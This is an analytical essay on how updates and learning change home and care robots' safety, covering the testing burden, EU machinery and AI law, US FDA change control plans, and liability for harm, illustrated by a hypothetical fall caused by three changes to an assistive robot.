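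A model that recognises harmful requests when answering in words may not do so when producing other outputs. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78.0 per cent of harmful requests on one set of test cases when it had to answer a question about an image, but only 9.7 per cent when it had to mark an object's location, which is closer to what a robot must do before reaching for the object. Fine-tuning on safety examples raised these figures to 92.9 and 96.5 per cent. However, when the model had to mark locations, it refused only 59 per cent of requests that would harm the robot and 64 per cent of those that would harm property.

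Stating a safety rule to a robot model also has mixed effects on its movements. Peng and colleagues trained and tested π0.5 with the safety requirement either included in its instructions or left out. Among runs in which the robot engaged with the objects, including the requirement raised the share that were safe from 61 to 74 per cent in tasks with jars, but lowered it from 70 to 62 per cent in stacking tasks.

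### Thirty thousand trials after an update

Because training can change a robot's behaviour in so many ways, the obvious response is to test it again afterwards. The number of trials needed depends on how low a failure rate the maker wants to show. If a robot fails at a rate p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance is 5 per cent when pn ≈ 3, so after n trials without a failure, the maker can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

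After the refusal training, the arm completed none of the 100 dangerous hand-overs to the mannequin, but its true rate of completing them could still be as high as 3 per cent. By the same calculation, a maker needs 30,000 hand-overs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000, and if the maker retrains the robot to correct that failure, the count starts again from zero.

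At one hand-over every 30 seconds, 30,000 trials take 250 hours, or just over ten days of continuous running on one test rig. Testing 20 skills separately would take 5,000 hours. If monthly updates could affect every skill, the maker would need seven rigs running day and night. A large company could afford this, but a repairer or a family member could not. Showing that a skill's failure rate is below one in a million would take almost three years on one rig.

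The trials must resemble real use and all test the same version of the robot. An arm that adjusts its grip after every hand-over would have changed 30,000 times by the end of the test, so the result would not describe any one version of it.

### Ways to reduce the testing

Simulation is the most obvious way to save effort, because a maker can run thousands of virtual robots at once. It also avoids the danger of training physical robots by trial and error, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes. Peng and colleagues checked how well simulation predicts reality by running three models on a physical Franka arm in 12 matched sets of conditions, with 30 runs in each. Simulated and physical success rates were strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.91 out of a possible 1, but violation rates were almost uncorrelated, at 0.09.

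Some of the unsafe behaviour seen in simulation also occurred on the physical arm. In both, one model knocked an object over before opening a drawer. Simulation can therefore reveal kinds of fault that the maker should fix, but 30,000 clean simulated runs would not show that the physical failure rate is below one in 10,000. A better simulator might predict physical failures more accurately, because the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones and were scored by a person rather than software.

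A maker can also limit the tests to what changed. This is reasonable if an update replaces only the speech recognition software and engineers can show that nothing else depends on it. It is much less reasonable for a fine-tuned model, because training it to do laundry may alter how the robot hands over a glass. The maker could run the old and new versions on the same recordings and retest only the skills for which their commands differ. But the recordings contain only situations that the old version encountered, and a small difference in the new version's first movement can lead to new ones.

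A *staged release* gathers the evidence from robots already in use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 home robots receive the new version first and each makes ten hand-overs a day. After 30 days without an injury, the maker has its 30,000 trials. But if the true rate is one injury in 10,000 hand-overs, about three people will be hurt in that time, and if it is one in 1,000, about one person will be hurt each day. The count also depends on people reporting injuries, and the first 100 homes may not include anyone recovering from a hip replacement. A staged release can reduce the number of people exposed to a bad update, but it cannot replace tests of faults that cause serious injuries.

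*Rollback* means restoring an earlier version after a fault appears. It limits how long the harm continues but cannot prevent the first injury. The home may also have changed since the maker or the family saved that version. If the woman has since had her hip operation, the old version may support her on the wrong side. If the new version also fixed a dangerous fault, rolling back restores that fault.

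### What this means for the three views

The evidence supports Winfield and Jirotka's warning that learning is likely to invalidate earlier tests, but not the stronger claim that retraining usually makes robots less safe. Retraining with SafeVLA or on HazardArena's refusal examples made robots considerably safer. Freezing a robot's learning also preserves any faults it already has. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, between 6 and 21 per cent of each fine-tuned model's successful runs broke a safety rule, so a maker who checked only for success would have frozen that unsafe behaviour in place.

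The case for readjustment looks good when the maker includes safety examples and limits in each retraining and tests every version before release. The daughter's lessons are harder to judge. If they only select a height and pace from a range the maker has tested, they need no new trials, but if they retrain the model, neither she nor her mother can know what else has changed. These experiments used simulators and robot arms under supervision, so they can't show how often an update makes a home robot more dangerous.

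Fixed limits save the most testing, because the maker does not have to test them again after an update that leaves the filter and the hardware unchanged. The first version of *SafeVLA* itself concludes that real robots will need external measures such as barriers or filters. *VLSA* (2025) reports that adding a filter to an unchanged robot model raised the share of simulated runs without a collision from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent, but more than one run in five still had a collision.

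Limits on decisions are even less dependable. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to block dangerous actions. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their tests but none of the hazards to property, and it wrongly flagged a third of the harmless cases in the fire category. After each update that might affect whether the home robot hands scissors to the grandchild, the maker would therefore have to test that behaviour again.

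## What the law allows to be changed after sale, and by whom

Repeating a robot's tests after every change is expensive, so it matters who is legally obliged to do it. In both the European Union and the United States, this depends largely on whether the maker foresaw the change. A foreseen change can usually go ahead without a new assessment, but someone who makes an unforeseen one may take on duties that are normally the maker's.

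The main law for robots in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Murphy (2026) writes in *Machine head* that the directive left owners unsure whether an upgraded machine needed a new CE mark, which a maker uses to declare that a product meets EU requirements. Mahler (2024) notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the Regulation does not mention robots by name, but that most robots meet its definition of machinery.

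The older woman's home robot is a borderline case under the Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. That exclusion probably covers a robot vacuum cleaner, but a robot that supports a person's weight is less obviously an appliance. If its maker sells it to compensate for an injury or disability, it may be a medical device. In most of what follows, we assume that the maker sells it as machinery.

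### Five conditions for a substantial modification

The Regulation calls a change that triggers new duties a *substantial modification*. A change must meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | On the home robot |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes the machine by physical or digital means | Stronger motors and new software both count |
| The machine is already on the market or in use | Changes on the production line do not count |
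| The maker did not foresee or plan the change | A height setting in the menu is foreseen; software from another firm probably is not |
| The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk | A faster arm does; a new voice probably does not |
| The change requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength | A second scanner wired into the stop circuit, or a wider base to stop the robot tipping over |

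The definition does not specify when the maker must have foreseen the change. If any time were enough, every update the maker decided on would count as foreseen, and the maker could never make a substantial modification to its own robot. The recitals, which explain a law's purpose but are not binding, suggest a stricter reading. In them, the European Union expects the maker's risk assessment to cover software updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market.

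The last condition suits a metal press better than a learning robot. If an update lets the home robot hand scissors to the visiting grandchild, it creates a new hazard that no guard or wider base would remove. The remedy is more training, or a rule against handing blades to children. On a narrow reading, even a dangerous update like this one is therefore not a substantial modification.

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading in which a new software filter counts as a protective device. The Regulation defines a protective device as any device, other than a guard, that reduces risk, and it accepts software as a safety component. The recitals also refer more generally to "new significant protective measures". It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

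Gradual change is another weak point, because the definition refers to "a modification", in the singular. If a technician raises the arm's speed by 2 per cent every month, the arm will be about 27 per cent faster after a year, though perhaps no single increase required a new protective device.

According to the recitals, repair and maintenance are not substantial modifications if the machine remains compliant, so a repairer can replace a worn motor with an equivalent one.

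### When a modifier takes on the maker's duties

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine legally becomes its manufacturer. A care home that substantially modified a robot would have to assess the risks, compile technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years, provide instructions, and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. If it later had reason to believe that the robot did not comply, it would have to correct the fault or withdraw the robot.

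Murphy, an in-house lawyer at the automation company Pilz, says these duties cover only the modification and its effects on the rest of the machine. He adds that when several firms have upgraded the same complex machine, it can be hard to work out which of them is responsible for what. However, the Regulation seems to limit the duties to the affected machine only when that machine is part of an assembly, such as a robot arm that works with a conveyor belt. A care home that modifies a stand-alone robot may therefore be responsible for the whole robot.

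Importers and distributors face a stricter test. The law treats them as manufacturers if they modify a product on the market in a way that *might* affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new guard. A dealer who increases the arm's speed could take on duties that a care home making the same change would not.

As an exception, a non-professional user who substantially modifies "his or her" machine for "his or her own use" does not become a manufacturer. This clearly covers the woman if she changes her own robot. It less clearly covers her daughter, who would be modifying her mother's robot for her mother's use. On this wording, a family member who helps for free might have to produce a declaration of conformity, though that would be odd. The exception does not cover a paid carer, who is a professional user, or a repair firm that the family hires to raise the robot's force limit.

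The exception sensibly limits paperwork, since few private owners could write a technical file. But it does not protect the visiting grandchild, who faces the same danger from the arm whoever changed it. Whether the woman would have to compensate someone the arm injured is a separate legal question.

### Learned safety functions and the outside assessor

Most makers of machinery may assess their own products. Baker McKenzie (2025) counts six categories for which the Regulation requires an outside assessor, and two of them concern learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other covers machines with such systems built in, but the outside assessor examines only those systems. A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too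 close, and could increase a risk if it failed.

The assessor is a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to check products. It can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's quality system, or inspect a single machine. The last option would suit a care home that had modified one robot.

These categories give makers a financial reason to keep learning out of the safety functions. A learned model that recognises people and triggers the stop may require assessment by the notified body, while one that only proposes movements for a fixed safety filter to check does not by itself require it. The distinction is less clear if the filter allows a strong grip only when a learned model classifies the woman as asking for support, because the filter is fixed but its protection depends on the learned model.

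The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing and certification, asks whether the term covers only systems that go on learning after deployment, or also those that their makers train and then freeze. It favours the broader reading, arguing that a frozen model still behaves in ways it learned in training and that nobody wrote as rules. Most machine learning in machinery is frozen before use, so this reading would send far more products to an outside assessor.

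Intertek cites no court or authority for its view, and it would gain business if makers accepted it. Still, the argument has some support. Mahler quotes another recital, which justifies the stricter rules by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen model can have all four. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, models that had finished training still broke safety rules in some of their successful runs.

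The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrower reading, because something that no longer changes is not evolving. The Regulation also requires makers to assess hazards that arise over a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, an odd phrase for a model that stays the same. Mahler himself treats self-evolving behaviour as self-learning and compares it with adapting after deployment. Baker McKenzie expected official guidance from the European Commission in 2026. Until the question is settled, a maker that uses a frozen neural network to detect people would be wise to plan for an outside assessment.

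### Bounds on learning and correction at all times

Annex III of the Regulation lists the safety requirements that machines must meet. Its rules on control systems combine two of the main views on robot safety. They require that what a machine learns be limited and that it remain possible to correct the machine.

Some of the restrictions apply to every control system. The maker must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of each version of its safety software for five years after the version was loaded.

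Three more requirements apply to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

1. The system must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space".
2. The machine must be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
3. It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

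So a maker cannot justify unlimited learning by promising to correct mistakes later, and it cannot seal a learning robot so that nobody can correct it. A robot with a fixed filter and a controlled way to replace its learned model could meet both requirements. If the broader reading of "self-evolving" is right, even a robot that the maker froze before sale would have to remain correctable.

Mahler takes the annex to require mechanisms for interrupting or correcting a robot's harmful actions. An emergency stop might interrupt a bad movement, but it would not prevent the same movement the next day, so maintaining safety seems to require some way of changing the model as well. The annex does not specify who must be able to make the correction, so the maker could keep that power to itself. The maker must also protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption, which gives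 it a reason to lock others out. The family does get some information, because the robot must be able to show, in an easily accessible form, which software it needs for safe operation.

The limits on learning are also hard to apply. Mahler observes that users often decide which tasks a robot performs and where, and that both may change when somebody updates its software or adds a new arm. He expects technical standards to specify how a "defined" space can adapt. The home robot's maker might define the kitchen, bedroom and living room as permitted spaces and let the woman exclude any of them. If she wants help in the bathroom, the maker must first assess that room's hazards, such as wet floors.

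Forbidding any change that *could* lead to a hazardous situation may also forbid too much. An arm that holds a woman upright can always hurt her, so on the strictest reading the robot could learn nothing about how to support her. A more sensible reading would forbid only changes that could take the robot outside the risks the maker assessed and accepted, and would permit learning within tested forces and speeds. The annex also requires only that the design come as close as possible to any objective that current technology does not allow the maker to meet fully.

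### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has its own rules on modifying AI systems it classes as high-risk. A change after sale is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance and the provider, the Act's term for the maker, did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. Unlike the machinery definition, this one does not depend on whether the change calls for a guard, so it would fit the scissors example better.

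A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act does not count *predetermined changes* as substantial modifications. These are changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. A deployer, distributor or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. So does anyone who changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

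These rules would have applied to learned safety components in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation. Mahler described the resulting overlap in 2024. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires event logs to be kept for at least six months.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed most of this overlap. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few of its articles apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot sold in 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on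 learning, but possibly not yet the added requirements.

The Commission must carry over the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Omnibus's list of what must be carried over does not include the rule that exempts predetermined changes or the rule that passes a provider's duties to a modifier. The Commission may use this power to amend only the annex, and the definition of a substantial modification is in the main part of the Regulation. The five conditions, including the one about guards, will therefore still determine whether a change to a robot that counts as machinery is a substantial modification.

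The AI Act's modification rules still matter for some robots. Medical devices remain in the part of the Act that applies more fully, and the main duties for high-risk AI in such products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recognising people's emotions, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A home robot that judges from the woman's face whether she is upset could fall under these separately listed uses, even if its arms count as machinery.

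The Omnibus also sets out how the first provider must help a new one. The first provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the first provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The Machinery Regulation's article on modifiers contains no such duty. A care home that became a robot's manufacturer by modifying it might need the original maker's test results to assess the robot, but that article gives the home no right to them.

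### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of a predetermined change in more detail. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the agency to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 sets out what a plan should contain for devices that use AI.

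The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A hypothetical rehabilitation robot guides a stroke patient's arm towards a cup. A learned model determines when the patient needs help and how hard the robot pushes, up to a fixed limit of 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-litre bottle of water. The maker wants to improve the model as more clinics use it.

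| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model that times and scales the help, up to four times a year; leave the 30-newton limit and the intended patients unchanged |
| Modification protocol: data and retraining | Use recordings from at least ten clinics, and keep the recordings of 200 patients for testing only |
| Modification protocol: testing | Release a version only if it gives badly timed help no more often than the current one, overall and for patients with severe weakness; run 30,000 movements on a test rig without exceeding the limit |
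| Modification protocol: release | Start with five clinics, tell the therapists what has changed, and restore the old version if injuries or complaints exceed a stated number |
| Impact assessment | Earlier help may reduce frustration, but patients who get it may practise less; measure how much of each movement they make themselves |

If a new version fails a test, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The plan also does not cover raising the limit to 45 newtons or treating children, and either change would probably need a new authorisation. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that differ between clinics or patients, so a plan could include a robot that adapts to one person's arm if the maker can specify and test the range of adaptation.

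Under this approach, the maker decides in advance which kinds of improvement it will want and how it will judge a new model, but it doesn't have to know what the model will learn from the clinics' recordings. The plan authorizes the maker, not the clinic, to make these changes. A clinic that significantly altered the robot's performance or safety specifications could become a "remanufacturer" under US rules, with regulatory duties of its own.

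### Three changes to the home robot

Suppose the home robot goes on sale in Europe as machinery in 2027. It has learned skills, fixed limits on speed and force, and a function for teaching it new hand-overs.

If the daughter teaches the robot to offer a glass from the left, using the teaching function as the maker intended, the maker has foreseen the change, so it is not a substantial modification and she needs nobody's approval. The maker must ensure beforehand that no lesson can lead to a hazardous situation, so it has to assume that some teachers will be hurried or careless. If she instead installs software that disables the force limit, the maker has not foreseen that change, and the private-user exception may or may not cover her.

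Second, a care home buys the same robot, and its technician raises the robot's driving speed in corridors from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. With the same brakes, its stopping time grows from 0.3 to 0.48 seconds. Under the earlier formula for the protective separation distance, without the terms that depend on the sensors, the robot must now keep 1.2 metres from an approaching person instead of 0.765.

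The legal result could depend on the scanner's range. If the scanner covers only one metre, the care home needs another one connected to the safety controls. That change meets the fifth condition, so the care home becomes the manufacturer. If the scanner covers two metres, the technician only has to enter a new distance, which may not be a substantial modification. But a technician who forgets to enter it creates a serious risk, which the definition covers poorly.

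The maker shares the blame if an ordinary menu allowed the higher speed, because the annex requires makers to prevent operators from making hazardous changes to settings. If the technician bypassed a lock, the robot's log should show it. EU countries may also make their own rules to protect people who use machines, so the care home may have duties as an employer whether or not it counts as a manufacturer.

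Third, the maker retrains the model that controls the robot's grip. The update needs no new risk assessment if the original one covered regular retraining with unchanged force limits and tests before each release. If the maker also adds a new skill, such as helping someone out of the bath, that skill probably falls outside the robot's defined tasks. Even then, the update to robots already sold is a substantial modification only if it requires new protective devices or measures for stability or strength. The maker must still correct any robot that no longer complies, and must ensure that the robots it later produces with the new skill comply.

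The results would differ if the maker sold the robot as a medical device:

| Change | Under the EU AI Act, if the system is high-risk | Under US device rules |
|---|---|---|
| The daughter teaches a hand-over | No new assessment if the provider determined in advance what the system could learn | No new application if the authorised plan covers learning in individual homes |
| A technician raises the speed | The care home becomes the provider if this substantially modifies the AI system; changing an ordinary motor limit may not | The maker's plan gives the care home no permission, and it may become a remanufacturer |
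| The maker retrains the model | No new assessment for predetermined changes; a new purpose requires one | No new application for changes within the plan; a new use probably requires one |

### Useful changes that nobody planned

Critics can object that such rules prevent useful learning. Supporters of readjustment argue that makers cannot foresee everything, but the easiest legal route is open only to changes that makers foresaw. For instance, if women who lean on the arm turned out to be losing strength in their legs, a plan that allowed only for better timing would not let the maker gradually reduce the arm's support.

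The objection is weaker than it first appears under the Machinery Regulation, because giving less support may not count as a substantial modification. It may increase the risk of a fall, but it does not obviously require a new guard or a stronger frame. The condition is narrow, so it exempts some useful changes as well as some dangerous ones. Under the US rules, the maker would be more likely to need a new authorisation. The delay is a drawback, but this change raises the risk of falling now in return for stronger legs later, so an outside expert has good reason to examine it before it reaches a thousand homes.

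Small firms bear more of the burden. According to the recitals, about 98 per cent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. Under the Regulation, notified bodies should take these firms' needs into account when setting fees, but a lower fee does not cover the cost of 30,000 trials. A large maker can spread that cost over every robot it sells, while a repairer who adapts one robot for one woman cannot. The rules could therefore leave people with unusual needs dependent on whether the maker thinks it worthwhile to plan for them.

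### Permission that makers write for themselves

The opposite objection is that the maker could describe its planned changes so broadly that almost any update would be allowed, for example as "improvements to performance and user experience". The strength of this objection depends on whether an outsider reviews the description before the sale. The FDA reviews a change control plan and can refuse to authorise a vague one. In Europe, a notified body can examine learned safety functions. But if the maker of a robot may assess its own product, no outsider has to read its list of foreseen changes before the sale.

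Defenders can reply that the maker is still legally responsible for the result. Authorities can demand the maker's technical documentation, including source code where they need it to check compliance, and can have unsafe products withdrawn. These powers give a careful company a reason to describe its changes honestly, but they help less against a careless one, since an authority may not ask for the documents until somebody has been hurt.

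The maker's list also affects independent repairers and buyers. If it leaves out a longer arm, a repairer who fits one has made an unforeseen change and may become the manufacturer, while the maker can offer the same arm as a planned upgrade. The definition of a substantial modification does not require the maker to tell buyers which changes it foresaw. If the maker published the list, the woman's family could check before buying the robot whether anyone but the maker could adapt it after her hip operation.

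## Who answers when a changed robot does harm

A family that knows who is allowed to adapt its robot still doesn't know who would answer for the harm if the adapted robot let the older woman fall. Answering for an accident can mean accepting blame, explaining what went wrong or paying compensation, and different people may have these duties.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines can do harm for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible. His argument has three premises:

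1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine loses some of its control as the machine learns.
3. Nobody else gains enough control to take the maker's place.

The maker of an ordinary machine hands over control by telling the operator what the machine will do. Even a candle comes with unwritten instructions of this kind. An owner who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine cannot come with complete instructions, because its behaviour depends partly on what happens to it after deployment.

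Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves battery power. It injures a child while galloping around the apartment. Nobody at Sony programmed it to gallop, and the parents had only switched on the toy.

Matthias gives several reasons why the maker loses control. Nobody can look at a neural network's internal values and tell what it has learned. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors to improve, and it makes them out of its maker's sight, among people and situations the maker cannot predict. He thought society would not give up such machines, so morality and law would have to deal with the gap.

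### What the maker still controls

People can be responsible for harm they could not control when it happened. A drunk driver who cannot steer is still to blame for the crash because he chose to drink before driving. Although the maker of the galloping dog did not choose the gallop, it chose to let the robot experiment with its gait near children, and it could have capped the robot's speed.

The premise that the maker loses control holds for single movements but much less for overall risk. Matthias considers the reply that a maker can know, for example, that 97 per cent of its lifts run close to their best performance, but rejects it because a statistic does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. Responsibility for selling a product doesn't require such a guarantee. A maker that has measured how often hand-overs cause injuries can estimate how many people its robots will hurt,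 though not which people. Knowing this is enough to make it responsible for the decision to sell. Makers today can also freeze a learned model, put fixed limits around it or replace it overnight.

Other people do gain some control, but each has only a little, and limited knowledge to use it with. The woman's daughter decides what to teach the robot but cannot see what else her lesson changes. A technician can choose a force limit without knowing about the lesson. The difficulty is then mainly that several people share control and none of them knows the whole situation, rather than that nobody has control.

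A common reply to Matthias is that whoever chooses to release a learning machine should answer for the risk. He partly accepts this in his footnotes, saying that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he adds that there may have been no safer alternative. He also argues that when a system detects lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, society as a whole has accepted its risks because of its benefits, though this defence works less well for a robot dog.

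The reply gives the maker a good reason to pay for injuries but does not show that the maker deserves blame for each one. Some accidents will happen despite careful design and testing. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and that society bears the cost. It is not obvious why a rare accident with a carefully tested learning robot should be different.

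### Four gaps instead of one

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) draws on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who distinguish four responsibility gaps. These gaps can have social and legal causes as well as technical ones.

Matthias described the *culpability gap*, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain their own or the machine's behaviour to one another. For example, the maker's engineer may be unable to tell the daughter why the arm let go. A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get this kind of explanation from a public body, such as a local authority that supplied the robot and then cut carers' visits.

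The *active responsibility gap* arises before anyone is hurt, when people who design or use a system don't recognise their duties or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. For example, a technician who lowers a robot's force limit may not think it is his job to ask what the family has taught it.

Compensation would help the woman after a fall, but her daughter would still not know whether the lesson caused the fall. A culpability gap may be tolerable if everyone was careful. The other gaps are harder to excuse because better records, training and a clear division of duties can narrow them.

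### Tracing each change to a person

The Roadmap has 31 authors and grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in September 2023. Its authors define accountability as the capacity to trace decisions, actions and changes back to specific actors, and they divide a robot's life into five phases:

1. The original manufacturer designs and makes the robot.
2. The manufacturer or third parties prepare it for use in a real environment.
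3. Somebody updates its hardware or software.
4. The robot operates in the real world.
5. Somebody maintains it after deployment.

In the design phase, the robot's builders must document its hardware, software and goals, and its predicted and emerging functions. Before release, an independent organisation should check the prototype in seven ways, including looking at and listening to the robot, testing it under normal and abnormal conditions, and reviewing the circuit diagrams, code and risk assessment.

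Araiza-Illan and colleagues want every later change to hardware or software to be accountable, and every remote software change to be verifiable too. They also say such changes should be defined at the design stage and avoided if they pose risks. Read literally, the condition about risks would rule out almost any update to an arm that supports a person, since even an improvement carries some risk.

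The Roadmap is less definite about who may make these changes. It asks whether only the manufacturer will update the hardware or other firms will too, whether users will be able or allowed to modify the robot, and who will update its software. It treats these as questions that somebody must settle for each robot, and it states that it does not cover the legal side.

The phases fit an update from the maker better than they fit a robot that adjusts its grip after every hand-over, because that robot changes while it operates and no person makes the change. To trace such a change, the maker would have to save copies of what the robot has learned. If the robot did ten hand-overs a day, a daily copy would let an investigator trace unsafe behaviour to a period of about ten hand-overs. Knowing when the robot changed would not settle who should pay for the injury.

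### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

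The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products from 9 December outside both the old and the new rules. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. The two regimes will therefore run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

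EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its Act on 27 October, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports, while Spain was still at an early stage that month. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company. The claim would depend on existing national law, which the courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

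Software counts as a product under the Directive, so a firm that supplies a robot's foundation model can be liable alongside the robot's maker. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a robot for sale can be liable for defects in the software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the September 2024 text of the same law, state more directly that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This closely matches the reply to Matthias that whoever releases a learning machine is responsible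 for its risk.

Makers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot do so if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A maker has control if it supplies or authorises a change, and for as long as it can send updates. A company that can still update its robots therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that their software was safe when they left the factory.

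Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. The Directive uses product-safety law's definition of "substantial" where there is one, so the Machinery Regulation's narrow definition matters here too. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part the modification did not affect. Repairers who make no substantial modification are not liable under the Directive.

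### A fall with three causes

Suppose that the home robot goes on sale as machinery early in 2027. When the woman stands up, its arm supports her with up to 250 newtons of force. If she leans on it harder than that, it lowers her slowly back into the chair. Three people then change the robot:

- In March, after her hip operation, her daughter teaches the arm to offer support on the other side and farther forward. The woman now leans on it with up to 200 newtons instead of 160.
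- In April, a technician from a home-care company sees bruises on her arm and lowers the limit from 250 to 180 newtons. The robot now sometimes sits her down again, which the family finds annoying but harmless.
- In May, the maker sends an overnight update. The new software makes the arm let go when the load passes the limit, because the old response had trapped another customer's hand.

The next morning she leans on the arm with 200 newtons. It lets go, and she falls and breaks her wrist.

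An investigator would need the robot's software versions, the history of its settings, the recording of the daughter's lesson and the force readings from the fall. The log that the Machinery Regulation requires should show when the update arrived and when the technician changed the limit, but it might not include the lesson. Somebody would also have to copy the robot's memory before another update or lesson overwrote it.

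The investigator can separate the causes by repeating the movement with a weighted dummy and undoing one change at a time. The dates alone would make the update look like the only cause, because the fall happened the morning after it.

| What the investigator restores | Load and limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 N against 180 N; the arm lets go | The dummy falls |
| The software from before May | 200 N against 180 N; the arm lowers the load | The dummy returns to the chair |
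| The limit from before April | 200 N against 250 N | The arm holds |
| The movement from before March | 160 N against 180 N | The arm holds |

Undoing any one of the three changes prevents the fall, so all three contributed to it. If the dummy fell with the new software but the old limit and the old movement, the update alone would have been enough to cause the fall.

Under the Directive, the maker would probably be liable for all of the woman's damage. People may reasonably expect a robot that steadies them not to let go just as they lean on it. The maker provided the adjustable limit, the teaching function and the update, so it cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale. The fact that the technician's or the daughter's actions also contributed does not reduce its liability to the woman, although national law may let the maker recover some of the money from the technician's employer.

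The woman would have help reconstructing all this. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose its test records, and if the maker doesn't, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot lacks a legally required log. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely. German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, as A&O Shearman explains, so the home-care company might have to hand over its records.

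The technician chose a value that the menu allowed, which is not a substantial modification, so his employer is not liable under the Directive. The employer might still be liable for negligence under national law if he should have checked the arm with the woman's weight on it. The daughter was not acting commercially, so she does not count as a manufacturer either. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person, or someone she is responsible for, was at fault. The woman would not normally be responsible for an adult daughter, but she might be responsible for a carer she employs.

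### Where the law is unclear

The outcome would be less certain if the technician had fitted weaker motors and rewired the safety controls. That could be a substantial modification, but his employer becomes a manufacturer only if it then puts the robot on the market or into service. This condition may not be met if the robot never left the woman's living room. Under the European Union's recitals, a product changed through software counts as made available again when the modification is made, but the recitals do not make clear whether the same applies to new motors.

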